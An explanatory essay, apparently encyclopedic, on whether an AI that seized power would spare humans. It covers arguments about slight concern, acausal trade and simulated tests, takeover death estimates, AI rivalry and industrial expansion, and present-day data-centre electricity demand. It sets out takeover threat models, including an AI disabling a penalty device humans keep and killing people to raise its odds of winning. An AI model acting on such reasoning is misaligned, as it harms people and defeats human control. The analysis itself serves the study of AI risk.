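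Humans might try to keep some way of penalizing a breach, such as a device that would destroy something valuable to the AI unless they regularly reset it. The AI would then have a reason to find and disable the device, and it could take as long as it liked.

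## Whether a slight concern for humans would be enough

In a 2023 reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argued that an AI might spare humans if it cared about them a little, even if they couldn't punish it and it gained nothing by trading with them. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI only a trillionth to a billionth of its resources, so even a tiny preference for or against them could determine whether it killed them.

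Christiano compared this with what people spend. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Most societies would pay far more than that to protect the environment, to avoid killing strangers, or to show respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. A billionth, the top of his range, is about $100,000 a year, which might pay for two park rangers.

The comparison with humanity's spending slightly overstates the case that a small concern would be enough, because that spending comes from billions of people with different concerns. The few who care most about an endangered frog can pay to protect it while everyone else ignores it. A single AI might contain no such minority. If many AIs shared power, a thousandth of them could raise a billionth of all resources by each giving a millionth of their own, but this would help humans only if the other AIs agreed to leave humans alone.

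### Preferences left over from training

Christiano expects a trained mind to have messy preferences, and the more separate preferences it has, the more likely it is that one of them favours humans. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same reasoning to argue that an AI with many goals would probably have an open-ended one. Both arguments are weaker if the goals aren't independent. Both conclusions could also be true. The AI would then want unlimited resources and care slightly about humans, and the outcome would depend on how it weighed the two.

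Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and they care slightly about weaker creatures. Christiano thinks humans would give more than a millionth of their resources to protecting those creatures. Humans evolved this concern without anyone designing them to have it, so he finds it strange to be confident that AI systems will have a million times less of it.

Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that evolution favoured human kindness only because it happened to go along with reproductive success. Many of the details of that kindness depend on how humans evolved. A very different mind would probably fill in those details differently, and humans might not recognise the result as kindness.

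Yudkowsky listed features of human history that encouraged kindness, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano counted about ten and thought such a long list supported his own view, because other minds would have their own causes of kindness. AI systems, for example, learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and developers reward them for seeming kind.

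Whether a long list of causes makes kindness likely depends on how they combine. Suppose there are ten causes, and a new kind of mind has an even chance of having each. If kindness requires all ten, about one mind in 1,000 will be kind, but if any one is enough, about 999 in 1,000 will be. Christiano thinks each cause adds some kindness independently, which seems more natural than requiring all ten. Nobody has tested this on minds other than ours.

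He accepted one argument against his view. Evolution shaped human kindness before people were clever enough to notice every case where it didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness often lowered the AI's scores, training would eventually remove it. He doubted that this would happen unless kindness was a real disadvantage in the training tasks.

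### Regard for those who already exist

An AI might also respect other beings without being especially fond of humans. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that AI systems trained on human culture might learn not to trample on anyone who can be harmed. Such an AI would not want to create humans if none existed, but it would leave existing humans alone, as it would a race of intelligent octopuses.

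A slight concern for humans might not survive long reflection. One participant in the debate expected that, after enough thought, he would see no reason to favour beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over better ones who could exist instead. He compared this to the way modern people, though no less caring than their ancestors, no longer think in terms of the spirits their ancestors thanked for the harvest, and so do nothing for them. The comparison is weak in one respect, because people stopped serving the spirits when they concluded that spirits didn't exist, while an AI that reflected for a long time would still know that humans do.

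Christiano didn't believe that humans would give up 99% of their concern for existing creatures if they had longer to think. But that is a guess about humans, and an AI might reflect differently.

### Payment by others

An AI with no concern for humans might keep them alive because someone else would pay for them. The simplest buyer would be an alien civilisation that the AI's ships eventually meet. Soares accepts that an AI might record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens, who might then keep the people in a kind of zoo. But the aliens would have to want humans in particular. A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research doubted that many would, since a trillion happy beings of another kind might please them just as much.

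Other proposals involve parties the AI could never contact. In an *acausal trade*, each party does something the other wants because each can work out how the other is likely to reason. For example, a hiker in a remote hut burns wood that a stranger left, then chops more for the next visitor. His chopping can't have caused the stranger to leave wood. But if hikers think alike, any reasoning that led him not to chop would have led the stranger to do the same, and he would have found no wood.

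The AI's partners in such a trade might be civilisations beyond its reach that kept control of their own AI systems. If they predicted that this AI would spare its humans, they might use a little of their matter for whatever it valued, such as paperclips. Neither side could check that the other had kept the bargain.

In a looser version, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, the AI can cooperate without a particular partner. It treats its own choice as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere will choose, so it helps them a little with their goals and expects them to help with its own. Christiano thought this was enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilisation.

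He also described a more concrete arrangement. Humans who had kept control could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, then reward the ones that treated people kindly. An AI that really had won couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these tests. Let q be the probability that it is, R the reward and c the cost of sparing humans, with R and c both measured as shares of what the AI would gain by winning. An AI that values every unit of resources equally does better by sparing them if:

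q × R > (1 − q) × c

If an AI would give up a billionth of the available resources by sparing humans, and would receive a thousandth of them as a reward if the situation were a test, it should spare humans if it thinks the chance that it is being tested is more than about one in a million.

Soares said that evidential cooperation looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he examined it closely. The AI would also have to accept this style of reasoning, and some civilisations would have to keep control and want to use their resources this way. If humans almost never kept control, the few who did would have very little to offer the many AIs that had taken control. Greenblatt thinks that even a tiny fraction of civilisations could offer enough, but adds that someone might instead reward an AI for harming humans, to threaten those who care about them.

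The reader who doubted the aliens gave at most a 10 to 15% chance that an AI would care even slightly about humans for any of these reasons. He gave about 1% to preferences from training, 1% to trade with humans elsewhere and 5 to 10% to dealings with aliens. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motive at about 85%. He says trade with others contributes somewhat more to that figure than the AI's own concern, so someone who finds acausal trade unconvincing should be less optimistic than Greenblatt.

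### A better version of humans

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans. He doesn't expect this to save anyone, because the AI could build a version that it liked better. For example, if training had left an AI with a fondness for satisfied users, a machine that was delighted by every answer would suit it better than a person. An AI might also change humanity deeply, just as people preserving a wilderness might change it deeply to stop animals from suffering.

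Soares considers slight concern for humans almost as hard to produce as full alignment, because the AI would have to care about actual people, in a way they would welcome, and continue to do so as it became more capable. Developers who could achieve this would have solved most of the problem, since they would then only need to make the concern stronger.

Christiano replied that humans evolved some concern for other creatures without anyone designing them to have it, so developers' inability to produce such concern on purpose doesn't show that AI systems won't have it. But developers couldn't count on concern that arises by accident.

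The two also disagreed about what a slightly caring AI would do. Soares imagined one that granted every human wish, so that only the most careful people avoided wrecking their own lives. He also asked how an AI should satisfy a baby's preferences, and whether it should let the baby grow up. Christiano answered that people trying to help some creatures normally try something else if the creatures hate the proposed help. An AI that asked its beneficiaries would soon learn that they didn't want to be killed and replaced.

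Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep existing humans and warp them rather than kill them, but he still doubted that it would care about humans in the way they want. In the formal model of regions, an agent that valued the wrong state of the human region overwrote it, and an AI that merely likes human-shaped things would do the same. Christiano's argument requires an AI that cares what existing people want, because substitutes for those people would not satisfy that concern.

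### A slight preference and a slight share

Even the right kind of concern may not be enough. One critic of Greenblatt's notes pointed out that a person who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of his pantry with apples. An AI could likewise prefer a world with humans to the same world without them, and still give humans nothing because it preferred to use the resources for something else.

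The reachable universe has about 20 billion galaxies, so one part in a billion of it is 20 galaxies. Suppose an AI values each galaxy equally and human survival as much as one galaxy. It would spare humans if doing so delayed it by a month, which would lose it about a quarter of a galaxy, but not if doing so lost it 20 galaxies. If it valued human survival only as much as a single star, it would refuse even the month's delay.

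Greenblatt replied that he was using "slight motivation" differently, to mean that the AI would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources for humans, however much that was in absolute terms. He thinks people often care in this way. Even those who mostly want to maximise total welfare, he wrote, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He agreed that an AI would have no reason to keep humans if it cared only about how matter ended up arranged.

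The critic thought this kind of caring suited humans, whose minds contain many competing motives, better than a typical AI trained by trial and error. Neither the critic nor Christiano had direct evidence about what such an AI would value. The size of the universe strengthens Christiano's argument only if the AI's concern grows with its wealth, or if extra galaxies are worth less and less to it. The AI with a bounded goal, for example, would gain almost nothing from its last galaxies, so a concern worth far less than one star's resources today could be enough.

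A weak preference might also fail to last through a long project. The critic imagined an AI that chooses somewhat at random but is more likely to choose better options. Suppose it has a 99% chance of sticking to its plan to preserve the Earth each time the question comes up. The chance that it sticks to the plan through 1,000 such decisions is about 0.004%. An AI that settled the matter once and bound itself to the decision would avoid this risk.

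If an AI's slight preferences matter, so do any that would harm people. An AI might slightly prefer a more beautiful, law-abiding or productive Earth, and people might be in the way. Christiano mentions an AI that wants to turn specifically the Earth into a giant data centre, or that doesn't like humans very much. Greenblatt replies that an AI could usually satisfy such a wish and keep people alive somewhere else. He thinks an AI is unlikely to want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, but he doesn't rule it out, because humans are so prominent in AI training data.

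### Killing to win

Slight concern offers much less protection while an AI is still fighting for power. Suppose that killing most people would raise its chance of success by one percentage point. To an AI that values all resources equally, that increase is worth 1% of everything it could get, or ten million times as much as one part in a billion. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that only strong concern, such as an AI having human survival as one of its main aims, would greatly reduce such deaths.

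Killing people might not help an AI win, however, because it could provoke a stronger response or drive away human allies the AI still needed. Greenblatt points out that coups tend to kill few people. His critics answer that the leaders of a coup want a population to rule, while an AI with enough robots would have no use for one.

Slight concern for humans could also fail to protect them if the AI were very impatient, never acted on such a small priority, or were racing against other AIs.

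### Estimates of how many would die

Greenblatt counts it as extinction if an AI takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. His definition of death includes changing people without their consent so much that they become someone else.

| Step in Greenblatt's estimate | His guess |
|---|---|
| AIs have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive | 85% |
| That motive exists but isn't enough | 15–20% of those cases |
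| Industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people | 25% |
| Industrial expansion kills everyone | 15% |
| The takeover kills everyone, if expansion doesn't | 5% |
| AIs that want humans dead or greatly changed cause extinction | 4% |
| Extinction from any cause | about 25% |

He lowered his estimate of the chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough from 20% to 15% because he sees a 30% chance that AIs would care much more than slightly. Using the lower figure, he estimates about a 72% chance that humans would be protected from industrial expansion. He reduces the remaining 28% to about a 25% chance that everyone dies, because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. If humans don't go extinct, he expects about 35% of people to die. Including the chance of extinction, he expects about 50% of people to die.

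The result depends heavily on the probability of the first step. If that were 12.5%, the middle of the sceptical reader's range, instead of 85%, and the other guesses stayed the same, the chance of protection would fall from 72% to about 11%. Industrial expansion would then probably kill most people.

Other estimates measure slightly different things.

| Source | Estimate if AIs take over |
|---|---|
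| Christiano (2023) | About a 50% chance that billions die |
| Greenblatt (2025) | About 25% chance of extinction, and 50% of people die on average |
| Levin | About 89% of people die on average |

Levin gives a 63% chance that AI kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo. These estimates include futures without a takeover. He compares the low chance of a middle outcome to plane crashes, since about half of fatal crashes kill everyone on board and few kill around half the people. He also thinks defences such as hospitals and armies limit the damage until they collapse, after which deaths rise suddenly.

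An even chance of killing everyone or nobody also averages 50%, so a polarised outcome doesn't by itself imply a high average. Levin's average is higher mainly because he thinks a takeover would usually end in near-total death. One of his reasons is that AIs that defy humans today often seem confused or act out a malicious character. A superintelligence that behaved like this might kill people even at a great loss to itself, in which case it would matter little how few resources it needed to spare them.

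Christiano gave a matching estimate elsewhere in 2023: a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most humans would die because of one. He warned that his numbers had about half a significant figure, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* first put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, and later at about 20%. These figures are all judgements about minds that don't yet exist, and many of the people making them have been reading one another's arguments for years.

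Survivors would still have no power of their own. A patient AI might give them more than a shelter, because it would lose far less by giving them a whole star than by delaying its expansion for a month at the start. But they would depend on its continued goodwill, and other beings would decide what happened to almost everything else. Greenblatt thinks people should act the same way now whether a takeover would kill a quarter of humanity or nearly all of it, since losing control would be a disaster either way.

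One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay objected to treating death and loss of control as much the same. He argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about who gets the galaxies, so telling them that they will almost certainly die would be misleading if that isn't true. Soares guessed that people would care more about the wider future if they thought about it longer. He added that he wasn't highly confident that an AI would deny humans a small future, perhaps on an asteroid it had turned into a computer.

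## Competition among AIs, companies and states

The low estimates of what an AI would lose by sparing humans assume that one AI, or a group that acts as one, controls everything. If it stopped building for a month to keep the Earth livable, it would lose about one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe. An AI with a rival could lose far more in the same month, because the rival might keep building.

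### A month's pause between rivals

Suppose two AIs have industries of equal size that double every six months. One stops building for a month to protect the human habitat, and the other carries on. During that month, the second AI's industry grows by a factor of:

2^(1/6) ≈ 1.12

When the first AI resumes, both grow at the same rate again, so the second stays 12% ahead permanently. The first AI's share of their combined industry has fallen from 50% to 47.1%. If they later divide the reachable universe in proportion to their industry, the first AI will have lost 2.9% of it by pausing, more than a billion times what a sole ruler would have lost.

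The loss is larger if industry grows faster.

| Time for industry to double | Rival's growth during the month | Pausing AI's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6% | 48.6% |
| 6 months | 12% | 47.1% |
| 1 month | 100% | 33% |
| 1 week | about 20-fold | 5% |

Even a small lead can decide a war. In a simple model of battle that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, each side destroys the other's units at a rate proportional to its own numbers. If the units are equally good, a side with A units wipes out a side with B units and still has this many left:

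√(A² − B²)

If a side with 1.12 units fights a side with 1, the larger side ends with about 0.5 units, or 45% of what it started with, and the smaller side ends with nothing. So the AI that paused for a month could lose everything. But if defence is much easier than attack, a small lead isn't enough to win. An AI that could hold out against an attacker three times its size would survive every pause in the table except the one with weekly doubling.

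Any lead is enough to win a race for resources that go to whoever arrives first. If two AIs send equally fast probes to the same star, the AI that launches a month later will find the star occupied.

Christiano considered conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason humans would die after an AI takeover. He argued that moving a few days faster hardly increases the total resources AI systems can get, but can give one of them a much larger share. Soares didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the winner might soon have no need to hurry. But even a short contest could wreck the Earth, and an AI that slowed down to spare humans would be less likely to win.

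### An agreement to spare the Earth

If two competing AIs paused for the same month, neither would fall behind. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt therefore expects that competition would override an AI's slight concern for humans only if the AIs can't coordinate and any AI that protected humans when its rivals didn't would lose a substantial fraction of its resources.

Coordination is difficult because each AI gains by cheating. Suppose two AIs each value human survival as much as a share v of all resources, and humans survive only if both AIs pause. The table shows what one AI gets, ignoring the tiny loss from delay when both pause.

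| | Rival pauses | Rival keeps building |
|---|---|---|
| This AI pauses | 50% + v | 47.1% |
| This AI keeps building | 52.9% | 50% |

If v is one part in a billion, each AI is better off continuing to build whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which humans die although both AIs would have preferred them to live. If v is above 2.9%, each AI is better off pausing only if it trusts the other to pause too.

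An agreement that the AIs could enforce would solve the problem, even if only one of them cared about humans. An indifferent rival that held half of everything would lose less than a fifth of a galaxy by joining a month's pause. An AI that valued human survival at a billionth of everything, or 20 galaxies, would still gain if it gave the rival one galaxy to join. If neither AI cared about humans, they would have no reason to make the agreement unless someone else compensated them.

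To enforce such an agreement, the AIs would have to detect cheating before the cheat's industry had grown much. A week of secret building would expand that industry by less than 3% if it doubles every six months, but by 100% if it doubles every week. Large factories on Earth would be hard to hide because satellites can detect their heat, but weapons research would be easier to hide. The AIs would also need a way to punish a cheat before its lead became decisive.

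Human rivals have made agreements like this. In 1959, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases in Antarctica and lets each party inspect the others' stations at any time. But neither side needed Antarctica to win the Cold War, whereas the first AI-run factories would be on Earth.

The agreement would also have to bind anyone else who could start building. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, raises this difficulty for governments. If one American state banned robot factories, the factories would move to a neighboring state. If the United States and China both banned them, the two would still have to keep robots and capable AI out of every other country, and any country that allowed them would be vastly richer within a few years.

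### Why a few expanding AIs could be enough

A few AIs that kept growing could continue industrial expansion even if most AIs had satiable goals. Suppose 100 AIs start with equal resources, and 99 already have all they want. The last one doubles its resources every year.

| Years | Share held by the expanding AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 7 | 56% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 20 | 99.99% |

After 20 years, 99% of the AIs would still want nothing more, but almost all resources would serve the goal of the one AI that wanted more. Greenblatt similarly argues that if only some AIs want to expand fast, a fast expansion will happen unless the rest coordinate to prevent it or fight the ones that expand.

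The 99 could easily stop the expanding AI in the first year, when it holds only about 2% of the total. But each might prefer to leave the fighting to the others. If they waited, they would have to grow too, to defend themselves. An AI that wanted only to keep a stamp collection safe might then build an army, which would need land and energy.

Companies and states face similar pressure. According to Binder, a fully automated economy that reinvested as much as possible could double its output about once a year, while one that reinvested only half would double every 20 months. Over ten years, the first would grow 1,024-fold and the second 64-fold. If the two started with equal output, the second would end up producing 6% of their combined output.

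People in the second economy could still be very well off, because their supply of goods would also have grown 64-fold. They would be in danger only if the stronger economy attacked them or bought up something they needed. But a government that feared an attack might cut what its people received in order to keep up. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output for this reason.

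Parties that expand gain no such advantage if a single ruler controls everything or a coalition limits how much anyone can build. Rivalry is therefore most dangerous to humans when power is divided among many parties and no authority governs them.

### How fast industry could grow

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note for Forethought, estimates how fast industry could expand once AI can do human work. It describes three stages. In the first, AIs direct human workers, for example through phones that watch what each worker does and give advice. This might raise physical output about tenfold by making workers more productive, running companies better and moving office workers into manual jobs. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, very small machines build almost anything that physics allows.

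Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of the second stage in two ways. First, US manufacturers produce about half the value of their buildings and equipment each year, so factories that made only more factories might double in about two years. Good management by AIs could shorten this to a year or less. Second, a robot that cost $100,000 and worked day and night might do $240,000 worth of work a year, which would pay for another robot in five months. They lengthen this to about a year, mainly because the robots would eventually need new factories.

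Growth would then accelerate as robots became easier to make. Davidson and Hadshar guess from the history of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so they think the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

Competition would make it hardest to protect humans when they most needed protection. Waste heat becomes dangerous only after energy use has grown about a thousandfold, and by then industry might be doubling every week. If one of two equal rivals paused its growth for a month at that stage, its share of their combined industry would fall from 50% to 5%. The same pause at the start, when doubling took a year, would have left it with 48.6%.

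Land would also run short. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth could power 100 trillion robots, each using as much power as a human body. That is about 12,500 robots for every person. If solar panels turned a fifth of the light into electricity, they would have to catch a quarter of the Earth's sunlight to power these robots. By comparison, cropland covers only about 3% of the Earth's surface.

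Binder reaches a similar initial speed with a different method, using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. He calculates that a fully automated economy with 2017 production methods could copy itself in about a year, or somewhat under two years with construction delays. Starting from today's economy would be slower, because hardly any of the robots exist yet. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

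Both estimates assume AI that can do practically all human work, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. Nobody has built a factory that can build another factory without people. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that difficulty improving one kind of equipment could slow everything else. But a slow start wouldn't remove the reason to race. If production doubled every year, a country that began two years before its rival would have four times the production, which it could use to make weapons.

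Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. A town that needed a new water pump would then compete with robot factories for it, years before anyone had enough industry to overheat the planet.

### Losing resources without a takeover

Humans could also lose land and energy even if no AI seized power or disobeyed an instruction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs did all the work and fighting, companies and states could prosper without most people and would have less reason to look after them.

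Competition would push companies and states to hand decisions to AIs. A company that made managers check every decision would lose business to one that let AIs decide, and a country that kept human officers might fall behind one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues think that those who resisted would eventually be replaced.

Humans could be disempowered in relative or absolute terms. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a smaller and smaller share of what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs. AIs might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Supply chains might also disappear. If few people could still afford fresh food, for example, the companies that stored and delivered it might close, and even people with money would have trouble buying any.

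Competition can create an unlimited demand for resources even if every AI has only a modest goal, such as doing its job well. A company that has to outgrow its competitors can always use another power station.

Governments could tax AI companies and give people the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They compare this to governments that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, since it was already a democracy when it found its oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change. However, Norway's police and soldiers are people who could refuse an order to fire on other Norwegians, and a state that replaced them with AI would lose that safeguard.

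In a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. An interruption would allow time to pass laws while governments still needed people. But it wouldn't change what competition rewards, so people would have to pass those laws before progress resumed.

### Electricity today

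AI companies already compete with other users for electricity, mostly to run the data centres that house their computers. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, roughly double their present use. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), their consumption rose by 17% in 2025, and centres built for AI will cause about three-quarters of the increase to 2030. Volný's *93 obřích datacenter umělé inteligence může potřebovat výkon celé Velké Británie* (2026) gives a slightly lower IEA forecast of 950 terawatt-hours, or about 3% of the world's electricity.

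The largest AI sites are growing much faster than the total. The IEA tracked 93 of them with satellite images and estimates that their capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts, doubling about every seven months. When complete, they should reach about 50 gigawatts, which Volný compares to the United Kingdom's peak electricity demand.

A thousand terawatt-hours a year is still less than a millionth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. Data centres are limited by a shortage of power lines, power stations and the equipment to build them, rather than of energy itself. In Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas, planned data centres would need far more power than the grid now carries at peak demand, according to Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026). In many regions the wait for a grid connection is several years, and the IEA doesn't expect companies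 to build everything they have planned.

Governments have responded with new rules that give priority for grid connections to credible applications, sites that bring their own power and sites that can use less at busy times. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets grid operators cut them off in an emergency. With such laws, people can still supply homes before data centres when power is short.

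Some developers plan to avoid the queue by generating their own power. By August 2026, they had planned about 180 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity for data centres in the United States, almost as much as the whole European Union has, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. But Portfolio reports longer waits and higher prices for both gas turbines and transformers, which hospitals, factories and housing estates also need.

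### Household bills

A data centre's effect on household bills depends on who pays for the grid. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, and a million households pay $1,000 each. If a data centre uses spare capacity and contributes $100 million a year, each household's share falls to $900. If it requires new lines that add $300 million a year, and contributes the same $100 million, each household's share rises to $1,200.

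This fits the IEA's view, as Volný reports it. The agency finds no clear evidence that more data centres automatically raise electricity prices, and says that a large, steady user can even help a grid with spare capacity.

Where spare generating capacity is short, data centres can raise electricity costs substantially. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion in these payments for 2025–26 to data centres. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, though businesses pay part of it. The $9.3 billion includes the effect of data centres that companies had forecast but not yet built, so some customers were already paying more because of expected demand.

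PJM's prices are good evidence that demand for AI can make something people need more expensive, but they aren't evidence about what AIs want, because the demand comes from companies and their customers. A data centre would use the same amount of electricity if its computers were mining bitcoin. High prices encourage people to build more power stations, and technology companies have become the largest corporate buyers of renewable energy. But power stations take years to build, and households pay the higher prices in the meantime.

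### Land, water and orbit

Data centres would need little land compared with farming, even if they ran entirely on solar power. In a sunny place, solar panels produce an average of about 40 watts per square metre, so powering all 93 of the IEA's sites would take about 1,250 square kilometres of panels. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the world's cropland, although it could be a large part of one farming district.

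Water is also a local problem. Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating fresh water, which farms and towns downstream then can't use. Other cooling systems need much less water but usually more electricity, so a company that eases a water shortage can worsen an electricity shortage.

Several companies hope to avoid these limits by putting data centres in orbit. Solar panels in a suitable orbit get almost constant sunlight, and operators don't have to wait for a grid connection. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025 and plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

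A gigawatt of computing in orbit would need about 4 square kilometres of solar panels, compared with about 25 on sunny ground. It would also need more than a square kilometre of radiators, because a satellite can get rid of heat only by radiating it. Launching all this and replacing broken parts could easily cost more than the extra sunlight is worth, at least until rockets become much cheaper.

These plans give some support to Tipler and Schmidhuber, who expected machines to find better places than the Earth. But Google and SpaceX are also still building data centres on Earth, much as Soares expected an AI to harvest the Earth as well as the Sun.
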